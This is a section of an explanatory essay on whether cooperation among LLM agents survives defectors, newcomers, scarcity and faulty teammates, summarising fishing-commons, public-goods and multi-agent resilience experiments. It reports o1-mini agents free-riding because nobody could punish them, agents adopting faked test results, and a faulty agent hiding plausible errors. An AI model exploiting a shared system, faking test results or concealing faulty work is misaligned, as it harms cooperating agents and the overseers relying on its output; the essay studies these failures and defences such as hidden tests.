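Critics of emergent norms have good evidence. Tests of single agents missed the bias in the naming game, one agent in 48 could overturn a convention, and rejecting a cheat didn't stop others from copying it. A team convinced by this could keep its agents from communicating or remembering past dealings. Coalitions disappeared among GLM-5.3 agents without lasting memory, which suggests this can work.

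But isolating agents can also prevent useful cooperation. Dochkina's best teams relied on agents seeing one another's finished work, and Carlini's agents built a compiler in shared files. If agents on the server couldn't leave messages, they might go back to retrying commands that fail for lack of memory. The designer would also have to write a rule for every conflict and make sure the agents really were isolated.

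Defenders of emergent norms reply that designers can audit and redirect them. Researchers have both predicted and overturned simple conventions, which supports this claim. The evidence is weaker for norms about honesty or sharing, where warnings and the trained agents changed many agents' behaviour but rarely everyone's. Redirection may also come too late to prevent harm, because a designer has to notice a norm before correcting it.

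This approach requires the team to test whole groups again after each model change, pay for people or other models to read the logs, and give up some agents' privacy. If the team steers the group with committed agents, those agents may need to make up a large share of the population, as with Llama 2. The team must also control who can join, since a newcomer could steer the group too.

How much of this is worthwhile depends on the damage a bad norm could do before anyone corrects it. If the agents on the server adopt an awkward file name, the team can change it the next morning, but if they learn that the system accepts faked test results, the false results may already be in other agents' work by then. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and making sure that honest agents' warnings reach the team before the system accepts anything.

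## Does cooperation survive defectors, newcomers and scarcity?

A team that can correct its agents still depends on them to cooperate between corrections, and conditions may change before anyone reads the log. The shared server could lose half its memory, one agent could start taking more than its share, another company's agent could join, or one of the original four could start handing over faulty work. An arrangement that handles one of these changes well can fail under another.

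### How much a resource can give

Whether restraint helps depends on how fast the resource recovers. In a standard model of fishing, the fish left after each harvest breed, and the stock grows by:

growth = *r* × *R* × (1 − *R*/*K*)

Here *R* is the number of fish left, *K* is the most the lake can hold and *r* is the growth rate. Growth is slow when few fish are left to breed and when the lake is nearly full. It is fastest when the lake is half full, so the largest sustainable harvest is *rK*/4 a round. In a lake that holds 100 fish, this is 10 fish if *r* is 0.4 and 5 if *r* is 0.2.

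Suppose eight agents each need 1 fish a round. At a growth rate of 0.4, the lake can supply 10, which is enough for all of them. But once a harvest leaves fewer than about 28 fish, the stock grows by less than 8, and agents that keep taking a combined 8 will empty the lake. If each agent takes only 0.9, the lake stays well stocked, but all eight slowly starve.

At a growth rate of 0.2, no way of sharing the fish keeps all eight agents alive. If each takes 1 per round, a full lake feeds them for 23 rounds but has too few fish in the 24th. If they split the sustainable harvest equally, each gets 0.625 and starves. The lake can support only five agents indefinitely, so they need a way to decide who leaves as well as a norm about how much each takes.

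### Altruists that starved

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used this model to test groups of ten LLM agents in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Each lake can hold 300 fish. The largest sustainable harvest is 15 fish a round in the harsh lake, where *r* is 0.2, and 45 in the rich lake, where *r* is 0.6.

Gupta and colleagues hid the growth formula and the table of payoffs from the agents to make it harder for models to repeat a strategy from their training. In each round, an agent chose how hard to fish, from 0 to 1. Its catch depended on this effort and on the fish stock. It then ate a fixed amount and died if its store ran out.

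The agents could see how hard the others fished and how much each had, so they could imitate the successful ones. They could also give up some of what they had to punish one another. At the end of each round, every agent revised its own strategy and proposed a policy for the community. The group voted, and the winning policy went into every agent's next prompt. Punishment by other agents was the only way to enforce it.

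Gupta and colleagues first checked the set-up with simple programs in place of language models. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation faded faster. However, in their published settings, punishing did not reduce the punisher's own payoff, so the test left out the loss that makes norms and metanorms unstable in Axelrod's model.

The LLM agents started with either altruistic beliefs, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", or selfish ones, such as "Take as much as you can before others do". A run ended when the fish stock collapsed, when the first agent died or after 50 rounds, so one agent's starvation could end a run even when fish were plentiful.

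| Model | Harsh lake | Rich lake |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Lasted longer with altruistic beliefs | Often reached 50 rounds, especially with selfish beliefs |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | Lasted longer with altruistic beliefs | Lasted about 30 rounds with any beliefs |
| Four smaller models | Collapsed early with any beliefs | Often lasted longer with selfish beliefs |

In the rich lake, some altruistic groups of smaller models caught too little and starved. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o also settled on cautious harvests there and seldom tried larger catches, although the same restraint had helped them in the harsh lake. These results count against fixing an agent's generosity in advance, but less against a motive that responds to need. A drive that grows with hunger, like the one in Yoshida and Man's agents, would give a starving altruist a reason to fish harder.

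The starting beliefs mattered much less than the model. In the rich lake, the model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival and the starting beliefs for 2%. In the harsh lake, the models' results were closer, and only Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o differed significantly. With ten runs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed smaller differences.

Gupta and colleagues then removed the vote, the chance to imitate others, or both, using three of the models:

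| What the agents had | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Imitation only | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

The average across these versions and the full one was 21.0, which implies about 23 rounds for agents that had both. Imitation may have done harm because the agent with the most fish can be the one emptying the lake. The result favours an institution that lets agents set their own norm more than it favours letting habits spread by example. But it doesn't favour the vote for every model. With the vote alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds on average, while groups of the other two models lasted 32.3.

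### When agents pursue their own gain

Agents may also stop cooperating when the resource has not changed. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents at a time played a 15-round game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a shared fund, which multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. With all seven in one group, a contributed token returned only 0.23 tokens to the agent that gave it, but each agent gained 12 tokens if everyone contributed everything.

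Before contributing, each agent chose between two groups, each with its own fund. In one of them, members could also spend a token to add one to another member's payoff or to take away three. The researchers gave the agents no goal. They counted an agent as a free rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer:

| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Chose the group with sanctions |
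|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The bottom five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the ordinary models, and o1-mini groups gradually moved towards contributing nothing. One o1-mini agent explained that giving 0 tokens would maximise its own payoff because nobody in its group could punish it.

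These results don't show that reasoning makes models selfish. At medium reasoning, o3-mini never free-rode, and DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, kept the rich lake going longer than any other model. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high reasoning come from one run each, and all of these models are now old. Downes and colleagues suggest that better reasoning moves a model towards whatever the stated incentives reward. That would fit both experiments, because the fund's rules made the gain from free-riding obvious, while the payoffs in the lake experiment were hidden. If they are right, institutions that change the payoffs, such as enforced contracts, should work better on models that reason better.

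The ordinary models' groups contained no free riders, so their high contributions don't show that their cooperation would survive a defector. Their enforcement may also have been too weak to stop one. In a similar experiment, people handed out 1.66 punishments for every reward, while Llama 3.3 70B handed out 0.06. A group that mostly gives rewards can do little to deter an o1-mini agent that joins it, and generous agents are easy to exploit.

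An agent may also be selfish because its owner asked it to be. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told six models to design strategies that were either "collective" or "exploitative". They turned each strategy into a program that could play without calling the model again, which let them test groups of up to 256 agents.

Newer models tended to produce worse results for the group when told to favour individual gain. In a game about a shared fund, groups of exploitative programs from Claude Haiku 4.5 got the lowest possible payoff, while those from the older DeepSeek R1 still did well. But the older models did better partly because they ignored the instruction. Mistral 7B wrote nearly the same programs whichever attitude it was given. Claude followed both the selfish and the collective instructions, and in a game about a shared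 resource, only its collective programs achieved the best possible result at every group size. A model that follows its owner's wishes more closely is easier to control but does more damage when those wishes are selfish.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to switch to whatever model and attitude had earned the most. The table shows how much of the possible benefit from cooperation remained at the end:

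| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 20% | 12% |
| Averting a disaster | 52% | 20% |
| Shared resource | 73% | 5% |

Exploitative programs usually took over, except with the shared resource in groups of four, where collective programs came out ahead in all 100 simulations. By chance, some of these small groups contained only cooperators, and they did so much better than the rest that users copied them. A group of 64 is very unlikely to contain only cooperators.

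This favours limits that apply to every agent over motives that each user can choose. Willis and colleagues suggest that developers could train a bias towards collective welfare into their models, but a user who wanted the highest payoff could switch to a model without it. A platform that admits only agents with such a bias, or that enforces a quota, would remove this option. The simulation leaves out switching costs and communication, so real users might switch models more slowly and real agents might negotiate.

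### Unfamiliar partners

A newcomer can disrupt cooperation without being selfish, because it may not know what the others expect. The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested this by having teams build agents without knowing which partners or situations the agents would meet. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of scenario. In one, friends have to agree on a pub although each has a favourite. In another, workers gain from a strike only if enough of them join, and each striker loses a day's wages. The others involve haggling between merchants, an alliance between two villages and a reality show built around social dilemmas.

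In some tests, copies of a team's submitted agent formed the majority and had to keep cooperating with a few outsiders. In others, the agent was in the minority and had to work out how the rest behaved. The 25 teams' agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five clearly beat a simple agent designed to act rationally.

The agents did worse when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each requirement lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The ability to persuade best distinguished the leading agents from the simple one. The lowest-scoring agents were especially poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

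Every team in the contest had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small model that was modest even in 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. Several teams reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the final ones. This drop is more informative than the scores themselves because it suggests that the teams had tuned their agents to partners they already knew. Tests with familiar partners may therefore make cooperation look more robust than it is.

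GPT-5 Mini made a related mistake in Willis and colleagues' experiment. Some of its programs assumed a rota in which even-numbered players would cooperate in even-numbered rounds, although the prompt had ruled this out. When the other players didn't follow the rota, these programs defected to punish them, enforcing a norm that the others had no way of knowing. This was part of the reason groups of 16 or more did extremely badly in the disaster game.

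These results suggest that newcomers do better with written conventions than with ones they must infer. On the shared server, a new agent could find the rota in a file that every agent reads at the start of a session. The file would stop the newcomer from punishing the others for breaking a rule they had never seen, but it wouldn't teach the newcomer to persuade others or to deal with an agent that ignores the file.

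### A faulty team member

Sometimes agents share a goal, but one does its work badly. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent at a time into six existing systems without telling the other agents. One method rewrote the agent's profile so that it did its usual job but added hard-to-spot errors. The other corrupted the agent's messages directly, by default in a fifth of the lines or sentences. The tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, translating and judging the quality of text.

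| Structure | How the agents communicate | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent oversees others that discuss the work | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the small fall in hierarchical systems to an agent at the top that sees several answers to the same question. In one of these systems, two agents debate and a third judges, so if one debater is wrong, the judge still has the other's answer. This suggests that the protection comes from duplicated work as much as from authority. A planner that gave each task to a single worker would have no second answer to compare. Huang and colleagues also tested only two systems of each type, and the systems differed in other ways.

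MetaGPT, with its fixed sequence of specialists, was one of the linear systems. An early mistake in such a chain can affect every later step, but fixed roles can also help correct mistakes. Huang and colleagues added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages, and told every agent that it could challenge what it received. Together, these changes recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems. The result favours explicitly assigning agents to check work over relying on them to notice errors unprompted.

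Mistakes did the most harm in tasks where a small error can ruin the result. Performance fell by 22.6% in coding and by 4.7% in translation. A better model could also make the faulty agent more damaging. Rewriting the agent's profile lowered performance by 11.4% in systems running on GPT-3.5 and by 18.2% in those running on GPT-4o, which was better at hiding its errors.

These are old models too. With current models, an inspector might catch more faults, but a faulty agent might also hide more of them. Dochkina's teams, in which agents chose their own roles, recovered within a round when some agents were removed. However, a missing agent is easier to notice than one that delivers plausible but faulty work.

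### Keeping a norm and replacing it

In several of these experiments, cooperation counts as robust if agents keep behaving the same way under pressure. That is the right test when a defector appears, but not when the old behaviour no longer serves any purpose.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) separated the two. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute up to 4 to a shared pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability *p*. If each player contributes 20 over the game, each keeps the other 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40(1 − *p*) on average. Contributing is therefore better for the group only if *p* is above one half.

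The researchers tested five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Four of them contributed roughly an equal share whenever there was any risk. At a 10% risk, this left each player with 20 units instead of an average of 36. Four of the five contributed even at zero risk, when contributing could achieve nothing.

Misunderstanding doesn't fully explain this. When asked separately which strategy would pay more, several models answered correctly at different levels of risk, but their contributions hardly changed. The original prompt said the group "must" reach the target, but neutral wording made no difference. When the prompt said that only the player's own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing an equal share at high risk.

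The models didn't adjust enough to their partners either. When the other five players were programs that never contributed, the target was out of reach, yet no model settled on giving nothing. Continuing to give would look admirable in a test where every player was a copy of the same model and the risk was high.

A norm that fits the situation can also fail because it leaves no margin for error. If six players each contribute 20 units, the pool just reaches its target of 120. If one of them withholds 2 units, the pool misses the target. At a 90% risk of losing what they kept, the other five can then each expect to keep 2 units instead of 20, and the one that withheld can expect 2.2. Huynh and colleagues saw single shortfalls like this cause the failure of groups that would otherwise have succeeded, while groups that had contributed more than needed could absorb them. If the norm were to contribute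 22, five reliable players could make up for a sixth that gave only 10. This margin may be worth some waste in ordinary times.

Replacing a norm takes different abilities, and speed matters. In sample policies that Gupta and colleagues published from the rich lake, a DeepSeek-R1 group began by telling everyone to fish at full effort and had cut this to 0.6 by round 10. By round 40 it was cautiously allowing up to 0.65 and asking agents to give part of their stores to a common pool, but the simulation had no action for transferring fish. In the GPT-4o example, the target fell from 1.0 to 0.9, 0.8 and finally 0.6 over 30 rounds, although Gupta and colleagues describe GPT-4o's targets as essentially unchanged. That group also replaced its norm, but about 20 rounds later than the DeepSeek-R1 group.

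Agents can adjust too slowly to avoid running out. In the pilot by Downes and colleagues, Nova agents that had to maintain a reserve took more as the game went on, but 32% still ran out, typically in the seventh of eight periods, because they had taken too little early on. The pilot posed no real dilemma, so this result concerns the agents' ability to adjust, not their willingness to share.

Fixed rules are good at keeping a norm in place but provide no way to replace it. Agents can replace a norm by voting, if they notice that something has changed. As a middle option, a designer can tie a rule to the condition it depends on. For example, instead of allowing each of the eight agents 1 fish, a rule could limit the total catch to what the lake has recently regrown. The limit would then fall without a vote when growth slowed, although the agents would still need to decide who goes without.

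If the shared server's memory dropped from 64 GB to 32 GB, the old cap of 16 GB per agent would no longer prevent a crash. A cap of one quarter of the available memory would fall to 8 GB and still work, but if each job needed 10 GB, none could run. The agents would then have to stop dividing the memory equally and take turns, with three jobs running while the fourth waits, though none of the agents would have to leave, unlike those at the lake.
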